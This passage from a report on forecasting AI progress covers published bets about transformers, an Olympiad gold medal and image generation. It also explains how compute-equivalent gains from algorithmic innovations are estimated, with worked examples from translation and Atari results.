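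Frankle and Rush have left several such cases open. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each word to a few of them. A Manifold participant who asked Rush about this reported that such a model counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba and was told that a model could combine transformers with supporting parts that would not be breakthroughs on their own, such as a system for retrieving documents. That doesn't settle the question, because Jamba's state-space layers replace attention in part of the network and are hard to describe as supporting parts.

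Rush had faced the same problem in 2022, when Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate an output by removing noise step by step. Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle. Potts said Rush could lose the bet by being too generous.

If a hybrid did lead the benchmarks, deciding what to call it would do little to settle which part deserved the credit. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, compared its Olmo Hybrid with a transformer word by word. The hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, and words that require keeping track of what is happening in the text, such as which person a pronoun refers to. Its advantage almost disappeared where the text repeated an earlier phrase exactly, which a transformer can look up. Attention layers and the other layers in a hybrid seem to be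 good at different things, so if a hybrid won, Frankle could credit its attention layers and Rush could credit the rest.

Forecasters have mostly favoured Frankle, but by very different margins. Manifold's market on the wager stood at 56 per cent in August 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question with nearly the same wording, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), posted by will_aldred and elifland. It stood at 72 per cent with 13 forecasters in October 2024, and had reached 98 per cent with 19 forecasters by November 2025.

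Disagreement about architectures alone cannot explain a gap between 64 and 98 per cent on almost the same event. Manifold's participants bet play money, and about 130 of them had traded, so nobody had much reason to correct the price. They were also betting on how Frankle and Rush would interpret the terms of their own bet. The market with the comparison to recurrent networks was at 97 per cent in December 2025, with only weeks left, which suggests that traders had little doubt about the transformer's lead itself, at least up to that date.

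### An Olympiad gold medal

The bet that Christiano and Yudkowsky did sign, in early 2022, concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. They bet on whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal at that contest. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at more than 16 per cent.

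They staked reputation on it, measured in bits of evidence. If an event happens, the evidence it provides for one forecaster over another is the logarithm, to base two, of the ratio of their probabilities. With 16 and 8 per cent,

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano if none does

One bit doubles the odds an observer gives to Yudkowsky's way of forecasting relative to Christiano's. Christiano could gain very little by being right, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano noted that Yudkowsky would gain more if he raised his probability of a gold medal above 16 per cent, or if he bet on whether an AI would solve the hardest problem, which Christiano thought 4 per cent likely. He also wrote that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable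 not to update much either way.

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about Atari games in November 2021, Christiano had again asked for advance odds on events he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky did give such odds on the Olympiad, but for one event instead of a portfolio.

The terms of the bet caused trouble even though this contest was well defined. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalled that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, and that he himself had once put the chance of that below 4 per cent. He raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs. When they defined the bet, he used 8 per cent and the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a standing challenge to build an AI that wins gold. He hoped to settle the bet on whether an AI built before the contest could get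 a gold, which would exclude a system finished in December 2025 and tested on that summer's problems.

Traders worried about marginal cases too. One asked who would grade the answers, and another asked Yudkowsky what would happen if a model won gold but nobody knew how long it had spent on each problem. Yudkowsky replied that the debate had been fairly noticeable, so he expected that he and Christiano would work out how it had settled. He hoped they would write it up in enough detail to resolve the market.

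In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's problems, one point below the gold cutoff, though some solutions took far longer than the contest allows. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, enough for gold, with experimental language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the time limit. Yudkowsky won by the test Christiano preferred. Neither company's system met the rules of the Grand Challenge, which call for an open-source program that writes proofs a computer can check, but this seems a weak objection to a bet about whether machines could do the mathematics.

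The choice of target also mattered. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, since some problems that are hard for people, such as inequalities in three variables, are easy for machines. Christiano, who evidently wrote the reply, conceded that this might be right, especially as the AI could succeed in any of four years. In 2025, both systems instead won gold by solving the first five problems, and failed on the sixth, which defeated nearly all the human contestants. If the two men had bet only on that year's hardest problem, Christiano would have won.

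Christiano had written beforehand how a gold medal would bear on the question of scale and new methods. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on slow, smooth scaling. He therefore treated the result as evidence against his general picture, though only as one bit of evidence.

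The details fit both explanations, however. Between 2024 and 2025 DeepMind went from programs specialised for formal proof and geometry to a general language model, which looks like a change of method. OpenAI's researchers credited their result to both new reinforcement learning techniques and more inference compute, and neither company published how much compute it had used. The rise from 28 to 35 points looks quite gradual, though it happened to cross the cutoff for gold. The methods of 2023 might have won gold if a laboratory had made it a priority, in which case the date mostly reflects what companies chose to work on. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the 2024 programs with the 2025 budget, after giving engineers the same time to improve them.

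### Five pictures and a claim about size

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a bet that came much closer to a claim about scale. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures. It matched the mood of a request but often confused which object had which property, or who was holding what. Alexander expected larger models to overcome this, and he named size as the solution in the title of his post. A reader called Vitor thought that the failure was fundamental, because such systems had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving it would be about as hard as solving AI as a whole.

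They bet $100, with a deadline of June 2025. Alexander wrote five descriptions, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The best available program would draw ten pictures for each description. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would decide any dispute.

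Three months later Alexander announced that he had already won, based on pictures from Imagen, a Google model. Many readers disagreed, pointing to details that were missing or in the wrong place. Surge, a company that employs people to evaluate AI outputs, asked its workers to judge the pictures, and they also decided that he had not won. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the full term. In 2025 he tried the descriptions again on the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and this time Branwen agreed that he had won.

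Better pictures ended the early dispute about what the pictures showed, but they couldn't show whether Alexander's explanation was right, because designers had changed much more than size in those three years. Rush, discussing Imagen with Potts in 2022, described it as mostly T5, a Google language model that processes the description, with a diffusion model on top. DALL-E 2 had used a different kind of model for that step. For DALL-E 3, in 2023, OpenAI improved the training data by rewriting the captions to describe the pictures in detail. GPT-4o then generated images within a language model instead of sending the request to a separate diffusion model.

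Any of these changes, or a larger training budget, could have helped a program put the key in the raven's mouth. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot estimate how DALL-E 2's design would have done with the same resources. Vitor lost the bet because a machine drew the scenes, but the drawings don't show whether it used the internal world model he thought it would need.

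## How "worth ten times the compute" becomes a number

Unlike the signed wagers, a compute bet requires a calculation, which starts from two curves of loss against compute. Write the old method's curve as

L_old(C) = E_old + A · C^(−a)

and the new method's as

L_new(C) = E_new + B · C^(−b)

As before, E is the floor. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks faster with compute if the exponent is larger.

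The compute-equivalent gain at a budget C is C′/C, where C′ is the budget at which the old method has the loss that the new one has at C. The compute saving is C/C″, where C″ is the budget at which the new method has the loss that the old one has at C. If both methods have the same floor, E cancels and the formulas are short:

gain at C = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

saving at C = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

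When the exponents are equal, the power of C disappears and both formulas give (A/B)^(1/a) at every budget. One can call a method "worth ten times the compute" without specifying the scale only in this case. Otherwise, both factors change with compute, growing if the new method has the larger exponent and shrinking if it has the smaller one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a possible case of shrinking, in which one study claims that filtering the training data helps at small budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

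Researchers use the name "compute-equivalent gain" for both factors. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as C′/C, the extra compute the old method would need. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use the name for what this report calls the compute saving. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions equally valid but warn that their values differ unless the gain is the same at every scale.

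### A worked example

Suppose both methods have the same irreducible loss, and C is compute in multiples of the amount at which they tie. If the reducible loss is C^(−0.05) for the old method and C^(−0.06) for the new one, the old method needs C^0.2 times as much compute to match the new method at C. This factor is the gain. The saving is the factor by which the new method can reduce its compute and still match the old method at C, which is C^(1/6).

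| Compute C | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−5) | 1.78 | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^5 | 0.562 | 0.501 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 10^10 | 0.316 | 0.251 | 100 | 46 |

At C = 10^5, the new method's reducible loss is 0.501. The old method needs C = 10^6 to reach that loss, so the gain is 10. The old method's reducible loss at 10^5 is 0.562, which the new method reaches at about 14,700, so the saving is 6.8. If two people bet at this budget on whether the new method is better by a factor of at least eight, its backer wins if they agreed to give the old method more compute and loses if they agreed to give the new method less. Christiano and Yudkowsky were both more impressed by a new method that matches old results with less compute, and in this example a bet on that measure is also harder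 to win.

Both figures are correct because they measure the gap between the same two curves at different levels of loss, and the gap widens as loss falls. At C = 10^6 the saving is exactly tenfold, because the old method has reached a loss of 0.501 at that budget. Bettors could avoid the problem by naming a level of loss instead of a budget. Forethought defines the gain this way, as the compute the old method needs to reach a given level divided by the compute the new method needs.

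They would still have to agree on the level of performance, and this can matter more than the direction. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers. On their estimates, the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, and that needed for 88 per cent halves about every three weeks. Old methods can reach an easy target by using more compute, so new ideas look less important.

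In the table, the gain rises from 10 at 10^5 to 100 at 10^10 without any further innovation. Gundlach and colleagues show how this affects measured rates of progress, using a series of transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last. The advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, a constant taken from the literature, so they show no progress by the second measure. Forethought thinks this constant is too low and cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts also grows with scale.

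Below the compute level where the two methods tie, the new one is worse. At C = 10^(−5), it does only as well as the old method would with a tenth of the compute. An inventor who could run only small experiments might give it up. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to ordinary algorithms, where one whose running time grows with N but includes a large fixed overhead can be slower on small inputs than one whose time grows with N². They also cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature vision transformer did badly when given only as much compute as a 1989 convolutional network.

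### When the old method levels off

Now suppose the floors differ. The gain becomes

gain at C = (1/C) · (A / (L_new(C) − E_old))^(1/a)

and it increases without limit as the new method's loss approaches the old method's floor. Let both exponents be 0.05 and both coefficients 1, with a floor of 2.0 for the old method and 1.9 for the new. The gain is about 50 at C = 10^5, about 2,000 at 10^10 and about 15 million at 10^15. At 10^20 the new method's loss is exactly 2.0, which the old method can't reach on any budget, so the gain has no finite value. The saving at 10^20 is still finite. The old method's loss there is 2.1, and the new method reaches 2.1 with about a millionth of the compute.

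A very large gain can therefore mean that the new method is very good, or only that the old one has stopped improving. Davidson and colleagues say the measure stops being meaningful when more compute does nothing for the baseline. Hernandez and Brown (2020) came to a similar conclusion in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. If you go back far enough, the baseline is brute-force search and the factor is astronomical. In such cases, they recommend studying the whole curve instead of quoting one number.

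This matters even when the old method is still improving slightly. Hernandez and Brown estimated that by 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, had fallen by a factor of 44. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through its training images, but it was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

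Real methods may not have different floors. Gundlach and colleagues treat E as the unpredictability of the text, which would be the same for every model, and their fits gave values close to 1.9 for both LSTMs and transformers. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and its loss was still far above 1.9. Limits in the LSTM architecture could stop it improving at a larger size, as Yudkowsky suspects happens with old techniques generally, and these runs were too small to show that.

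A tester can also create an apparent floor by accident. The loss of a language model depends on its number of parameters N and the number of words or word fragments D in its training text:

L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β

Here P, Q, α and β are fitted constants, and the training compute is about 6ND. Someone could give an old model ten times the compute by keeping its size fixed and training it on ten times as much text. That shrinks the last term, but P/N^α remains, so the loss levels off above E. Davidson and colleagues therefore require the best split of compute between model size and data for both methods. They could not always meet this requirement. In one comparison, the larger model, Google's PaLM, was trained on too little text for its size, which they say made them overestimate the gain.

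If two methods do share a floor and both come close to it, the gain still exists but is very hard to measure. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute a method needs varies as the reducible loss to the power of −20. An error of 0.01 in the measured loss therefore changes the inferred compute by a factor of about 1.5 when the reducible loss is 0.5, and by a factor of seven or eight when it is 0.1. An error of the same size in E has the same effect. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, left E out of most of their fits because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, though they report that including it did not change their estimated rates in practice.

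### Accuracy, BLEU and Elo

In principle, the gain does not depend on the units of the score. If accuracy rises whenever loss falls, the old method needs the same amount of compute to match the new one on either measure. The units start to matter when nobody has measured the old method's whole curve, because someone then has to guess how much compute a given number of points corresponds to.

Equal gains in a score can be very unequal achievements. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise in accuracy from 89 to 94 per cent with one from 94.99 to 99.99. Both are five points, but the first removes a little under half of the errors and the second removes nearly all of them. BLEU, the usual score in machine translation, measures how much a program's output overlaps with human translations of the same text. Two extra points may be easy to gain for a poor system and very hard for a good one. Elo ratings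 have no ceiling, but converting a gain into compute still requires knowing how many points a doubling of compute adds. According to Hernandez and Brown, Katja Grace estimated this for chess and Go from the available literature and credited the remaining improvement to software.

A common shortcut assumes that a score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by k adds s points, an innovation that adds d points is worth k^(d/s) times the compute. Davidson and colleagues applied this to a technique that checks each step of a model's mathematical reasoning and added about 8 points to its score. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so the technique was worth 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. Had the extra compute added only 10 points, the same technique would have been worth about 70 times the compute.

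This helps explain some of their strangest results. Google fine-tuned PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific text to make a model called Minerva. The shortcut gives a gain of 1,700 on MATH, a hard set of mathematics problems, and 5 on an easier set called GSM8k. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and took them as a sign that the straight line was wrong. Without the line, they could only set bounds on the gain, but they were more confident in them. On MATH, a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a PaLM with 540 billion, so the gain was more than 67. On GSM8k, a Minerva with 62 billion parameters did slightly worse than the largest PaLM, so the gain was below 9.

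The difference between the two benchmarks is still large, and other cases are more extreme. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 when human raters compared answers and no gain on many standard language tests. OpenAI had trained it specifically to satisfy raters' preferences. Davidson and colleagues add that inventors may choose benchmarks that make their work look best, and are more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model when it favours them. Anyone who bets on a factor of ten should therefore agree on the benchmark before seeing the results.

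### Why separate gains need not multiply

Suppose one innovation alone halves the compute needed to reach some loss, and another alone cuts it to a third. Together they cut it to a sixth only if the second still cuts compute to a third once the first is in place. The second may save less if both correct the same fault in training, or more if they were designed to work together.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether separate gains multiply, using a small modern transformer. They measured the effect of individual components separately, then replaced four of them together with older versions. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the actual factor was 1.33. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the product was 21.7 and the actual factor was 7.9. The actual factors depend partly on the method of calculation, but using individual training runs instead of fitted curves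 would have given 2.7 and 5.9, which are also below the products.

The separate measurements were too high, which suggests that the components depend on one another. If they had merely done the same job, the remaining components would have made up for the one removed, and the measurements would have been too low. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in the original. In an extreme case, Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalisation from the image classifier ShuffleNet and could not get it to learn at all. Judged by removal, batch normalisation would deserve infinite credit, although they suspected that careful starting values would have let the network learn without it.

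Techniques that developers add after the main training run may interact differently. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several of them for the same task brings diminishing returns, but they found few studies that reported both separate and combined results. In either case, the credit an innovation gets depends on which others are already in the baseline, which makes it harder to apply Christiano's prediction about what a single clever innovation can do.

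### FLOP and other units

Most studies count floating-point operations (FLOP) because the count doesn't change with the price or speed of the computer. But the count misses real improvements. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, which makes attention faster without reducing the number of operations, and techniques that mainly make training more reliable. Counting FLOP also makes the LSTM look more efficient than it is in practice, because it leaves out the time processors sit idle while one step waits for the previous one to finish.

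A bet measured in dollars would give new methods credit for savings that came from other sources. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, had fallen by a factor of ten. In DawnBench, a contest to train such a classifier cheaply, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, partly because of better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware.

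Christiano accepted training examples as the unit for Atari games. This unit suits tasks where data is scarce or slow to collect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that game-playing systems need half as many examples every 5 to 20 months. But a method can need fewer examples and still use more compute on each one. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, reached AlexNet's accuracy in one-eleventh of the passes through the training images, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations. Hernandez and Brown therefore credit it with only a 4.3-fold saving in FLOP.

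Inference compute matters when a technique makes the finished model do more work. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model chose the best. This beat a single answer from a model with 175 billion parameters, which had used about 26 times as much training compute. But it multiplied the small model's cost per answer by 200. If the large model costs 26 times as much to run as the small one, each of its answers costs about an eighth as much as one from the small model and its checker. A bet that counts only training compute would therefore favor the small model, even though a company that answers enough questions would spend less with the large one.

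The same problem is larger for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was worth ten times the pretraining compute but made the models substantially more expensive to run.

Researcher effort is the hardest to measure. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the technique that checks each step of a model's reasoning used only about 0.001 per cent of the original training compute. But people also had to label 800,000 steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds a step. Hernandez and Brown considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with far more compute, but rejected this because no one could observe it. One could give the task to clever physicists who had never seen modern methods, but that would be very expensive. Hernandez and Brown settled on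 allowing a larger model, the additional data it needs, and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". This definition would suit a bet, though a judge would still have to decide when tuning becomes clever.

### Effective compute in forecasts

Forecasters use the same conversion to combine hardware and algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute. This is the compute needed to match a system's performance using the algorithms of an earlier date. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while algorithms became about 25 times more efficient. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does the same calculation for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold and better algorithms contributed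 a factor of about 80, so effective compute grew roughly 800,000-fold.

Cotra's forecast of powerful AI depends on a compute requirement measured in this unit. In a reply to *review of fun with 12 ooms of compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, explained that her method starts with a probability distribution over how much extra compute developers would need to build it with only their 2020 knowledge. A forecaster can count later algorithmic improvements either as reducing this requirement or as adding effective compute. Ho and colleagues note that Davidson built a similar idea into an economic model in 2023.

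Kokotajlo thought much of the disagreement about dates came down to this distribution, and he made it concrete with a thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagined that in 2016 a fairy made all computers a trillion times faster, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs). Five years later, OpenAI would have trained GPT-3 with about 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. He described what people might build with this much compute and the ideas of 2020, then asked how likely it was that some of it would transform the world. A reader who answers "very likely" has put most of the probability for Cotra's requirement below 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo did not assume that anyone would soon have that much compute.

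His question is the same as the AlphaFold one, but with a trillion times the compute instead of ten. The floor matters here too, because someone who thinks 2020's methods would level off before becoming powerful enough cannot name any finite amount of compute that would suffice. That person's uncertainty about dates is mostly about when somebody will have the missing idea.

Multiplying compute by an algorithmic factor works only if the factor is the same at every scale. In the worked example above, the new method at budget C matches the old one at C^1.2, so ten times the compute gives about 16 times the effective compute. A forecaster who assumed a constant factor would attribute the extra factor of 1.6 to new ideas, although the method had not changed.

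This matters most for forecasts in which algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips does not. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that effective compute might grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI systems fully automate research at an AI company. Natural ways of making such an estimate, it says, involve comparing the speed of algorithmic research with earlier years of human work. If part of the progress in those years came from larger budgets, the comparison overstates what better algorithms alone would achieve. Forethought accepts this but also sees an argument in the other direction. Larger budgets may make new kinds of method worthwhile, and the record at smaller scales does not show how many such methods exist or how much they would add.

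## Settling the question from published results: translation, Atari games and protein folding

A published paper sometimes gives enough information to estimate a compute-equivalent gain without rerunning the older method. Christiano tried this in 2021 with the paper that introduced the transformer, and he and Yudkowsky tried something similar with a program that learned Atari games. One can also try it for the AlphaFold 2 bet. The developers wanted to show that their systems were better, so they had no need to trace how the older methods would improve with more compute. A reader has to estimate that curve.

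### Translation

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) compared two sizes of transformer with earlier translation systems, giving a BLEU score and an estimate of training compute for most of them. The smaller "base" transformer trained for twelve hours on eight processors, using an estimated 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The "big" one trained for three and a half days, using an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The best older single model in both languages was a mixture-of-experts system (MoE). The best older result of any kind came from an ensemble of ConvS2S, a convolutional system. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The ensembles in the comparison took about eight times as much compute to train as the corresponding single models.

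The simplest calculation divides the older system's FLOP by the transformer's.

| Translation | Older system (BLEU) | Transformer (BLEU) | Older FLOP ÷ transformer FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | MoE, single (26.03) | Base (27.3) | 6.1 |
| English–German | ConvS2S, ensemble (26.36) | Base (27.3) | 23 |
| English–German | MoE, single (26.03) | Big (28.4) | 0.87 |
| English–German | ConvS2S, ensemble (26.36) | Big (28.4) | 3.3 |
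| English–French | MoE, single (40.56) | Big (41.8) | 5.2 |
| English–French | ConvS2S, ensemble (41.29) | Big (41.8) | 52 |

The transformer has the higher score in every row, so each ratio is a minimum for both the gain and the saving. The first row therefore implies a gain of at least six. In the third row, the ratio is below one because the transformer used slightly more compute, but it also scored 2.4 points higher. That ratio is almost no help in estimating how much compute the MoE system would have needed to make up those points.

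These minimums hold only if the older systems used compute efficiently, which is doubtful for the ensembles. The reader who reanalysed the paper's figures objected that ensembling is a very inefficient way to use compute. The ConvS2S ensemble used eight times as much compute as the single model and scored 1.2 points higher on German. If a larger single network could have made the same gain with twice the compute, the ratio of 23 would fall to about 6. But the reader also wondered why ensembles had been popular before transformers and not afterwards. Perhaps the older networks benefited more from ensembling than from being made larger, in which case 23 and 52 would be fair figures. The reader didn't know whether anyone had tested this.

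Christiano didn't show how he got his figures of about 100 for German and 10 for French, and no ratio in the table is close to the German one. Simple estimates from the table's scores come near both figures, though he may have used another method. For German, if each eightfold increase in compute kept adding 1.2 points to ConvS2S's score, as it did between the single model and the ensemble, ConvS2S would need about 280 times the single model's compute to reach the big transformer's 28.4. That is 115 times what the big transformer used. For French, if the transformer's score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute between the base and big models, it would have matched the MoE system's 40.56 with about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tenth of what the MoE system used.

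The German figure is a gain and the French figure is a saving, so they aren't comparable. Calculated by the method used for German, the French gain is nearly 190. That method also assumes that averaging the predictions of almost 300 networks would keep adding points at the rate the first eight did. It probably wouldn't, in which case the older method would need even more compute to reach the transformer's score, or could never reach it by averaging.

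The reader's estimates ran from no speedup to more than 300 times, depending on the calculation. One calculation divided each system's BLEU score by its compute. The result for the base transformer was about 6 to 40 times as high as for the older single models, and for the big transformer about 1 to 6 times as high. The reader thought this a poor measure because it ignores diminishing returns. It also puts the base transformer about six times above the big one. BLEU scores differ by only a few points while compute differs many times over, so the ratio mostly reflects how little compute a system used. The figure of about 40 comes from French, where the base transformer scored 38.1, below every older system with a reported score.

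Another version compared marginal returns, meaning the BLEU points gained per additional FLOP. Enlarging the transformer added 1.1 points on German and 3.7 on French, for about 2 × 10¹⁹ additional FLOP in each case. For the older systems, the reader used the step from a single model to an ensemble. The transformer's marginal return was about 5 times as high for German and between 100 and 300 times as high for French. The reader pointed out that this compares enlarging one kind of network with ensembling another. It also favors the transformer on French, where the base model scored poorly and so had much more room to improve than the older systems did.

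Estimates for French and German differ so much partly because of how the developers divided their compute. The French training set had 36 million pairs of sentences and the German one about 4.5 million. The older teams spent between 6 and 16 times as much compute on French as on German, whereas Vaswani and colleagues reported the same amount for both. The ratio of the older systems' compute to the transformer's therefore favours the transformer more on French, even if the architecture is equally useful in both languages. The older teams may have used more compute than they needed on French, or the transformer may have needed fewer passes through the data. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

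The FLOP figures are estimates. The transformer's figures match its training time multiplied by the combined speed of eight processors, each running at about 9.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so they appear to be calculated from running time rather than from a count of operations. If the figures for the older methods were calculated the same way, they include time when a recurrent network's processors were idle, and so overstate the number of operations it needs.

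The scores are no more reliable. Vaswani and colleagues give the big transformer a score of 41.8 on French in their abstract and table of results, but 41.0 in the running text. At 41.0 it still beats the best older single model, though the estimated saving falls from a factor of about ten to about seven. It no longer beats the ConvS2S ensemble, so the ratio of 52 is no longer a lower bound on the saving.

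The scoring method can change the result even more. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported that a retrained big transformer reached 29.3 on German and 43.2 on French. The same system scored 28.6 and 41.4 with SacreBLEU, a standard program that works on ordinary text instead of text already split into pieces. The 1.8-point drop on French is larger than the original transformer's lead over any of the strongest older systems.

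Retraining improved the transformer's 2017 scores by 0.9 points on German and 1.4 on French. The French gain is larger than the transformer's original 1.24-point lead over the MoE system. This fits Yudkowsky's idea of an innovation that starts only slightly ahead before other people make it much more efficient. But the older systems might also have improved if engineers had retrained them with the same care, so comparing the 2018 transformer with a 2017 recurrent network would attribute the gains from a year of tuning to the architecture.

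More training did not reliably help the transformer either. When the developers of the 2018 system added a large collection of text from the web, German training took more than six times as long and the score rose by half a BLEU point. French training took about one and a half times as long and the score fell by 1.1 points. A linear conversion from BLEU to compute would give an absurd answer for French, because the new data changed more than the length of training.

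Even the choice between BLEU and loss can change the answer. Vaswani and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct word a probability below 100%. This worsened perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, but improved BLEU. A bettor who judged the transformer by loss would therefore count label smoothing as a defect.

The transformer's backers would probably have won a bet at Christiano's fourfold threshold. The ratios against the best older single models, 6.1 on German and 5.2 on French, are both above four, and they understate the gain if those models were trained efficiently. A tenfold bet could have gone either way on French against single models, but the transformer's backers would have won it easily if the judge had accepted ensembles as the baseline. The paper doesn't show how well a recurrent or convolutional network would have done if someone had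 carefully enlarged it to use ten times the compute.

### Atari games

On 3 November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky thought that, if true, this might falsify Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the time. DeepMind had put substantial effort into an earlier program, MuZero, and trained it on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky did not use the ratio of the two frame counts to measure the improvement, because MuZero seemed to have reached a higher level of play.

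The figure of 100,000 probably counts the program's decisions, each of which lasts four frames. Christiano described the task as learning the games in two hours, which is about 430,000 frames at the Atari's 60 frames a second. Comparing the 100,000 with a count of individual frames would therefore be wrong by a factor of four, which is as large as the gain that Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up discussing.

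EfficientZero's developers said it was 170 and 180 per cent better than the previous best program on two averages of its scores relative to human players. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, first took this to mean 1.7 and 1.8 times the previous scores, then realised it meant 2.7 and 2.8 times, which he called a bigger deal, though still not a crazy one. Yudkowsky instead wanted to know how many frames the previous best program would need to match EfficientZero, and had emailed one of the paper's authors to ask.

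Shah thought this was reasonable to measure but warned that it would be noisy. Learning curves for Atari games are much less regular than those of the GPT models and often plateau instead of improving steadily with more training. On a plateau, the number of frames needed to catch up can become enormous or even infinite, as the compute multiple can for a method near its floor. Shah also doubted that EfficientZero's developers could easily produce the figures.

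Gwern Branwen guessed that MuZero Reanalyze would need about four times as many samples as EfficientZero to perform as well. MuZero Reanalyze is a version of MuZero that saves past frames and learns from them again, and it was apparently the only version that EfficientZero's developers had considered. This version used the 200 million frames. MuZero needed 20 billion without replay, so the choice of version changes the baseline by a factor of a hundred.

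Christiano found the fourfold figure plausible, although he suspected the true one was higher. He objected mainly to using MuZero as the baseline. He thought DeepMind had not optimised it for learning from very little data, and it had not held the record on this task even when it was published. By late 2020 the best program was SPR, from a much smaller academic group.

The two older programs, MuZero and SPR, had different strengths. MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead through possible sequences of moves, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. It trains this model only on rewards and its own evaluations of positions and moves, which provide little information per frame. SPR learns more from each frame because it predicts its own internal description of what comes next, which contains many more numbers. But it uses a simpler method, Q-learning, which estimates the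 future reward from each possible action without searching ahead.

EfficientZero combines MuZero's search with richer predictions like those of SPR. Beth Barnes, another participant, quoted the paper's explanation that MuZero's predicted next state ought to match the program's encoding of the actual next frame. This gives the model at least a few hundred numbers to learn from at each step. Barnes thought this was a "super obvious thing to do", recalled people discussing it around 2018, and was confused that DeepMind had not already tried it. Shah speculated that it might harm performance at board games, which would matter if DeepMind wanted one algorithm for everything.

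Christiano called the paper a "giant grab bag" and noted that just combining the earlier methods would have beaten the record by a significant margin. He took this as good evidence that the record had not been hard to beat. He also looked at the 27 games individually, treating an earlier program called SimPLe, the better of MuZero and SPR, and EfficientZero as three evenly spaced points. He counted eight games on which progress was both large and clearly faster than before. He suspected that EfficientZero's developers had thought hard about a few of these games because they strongly affect the averages.

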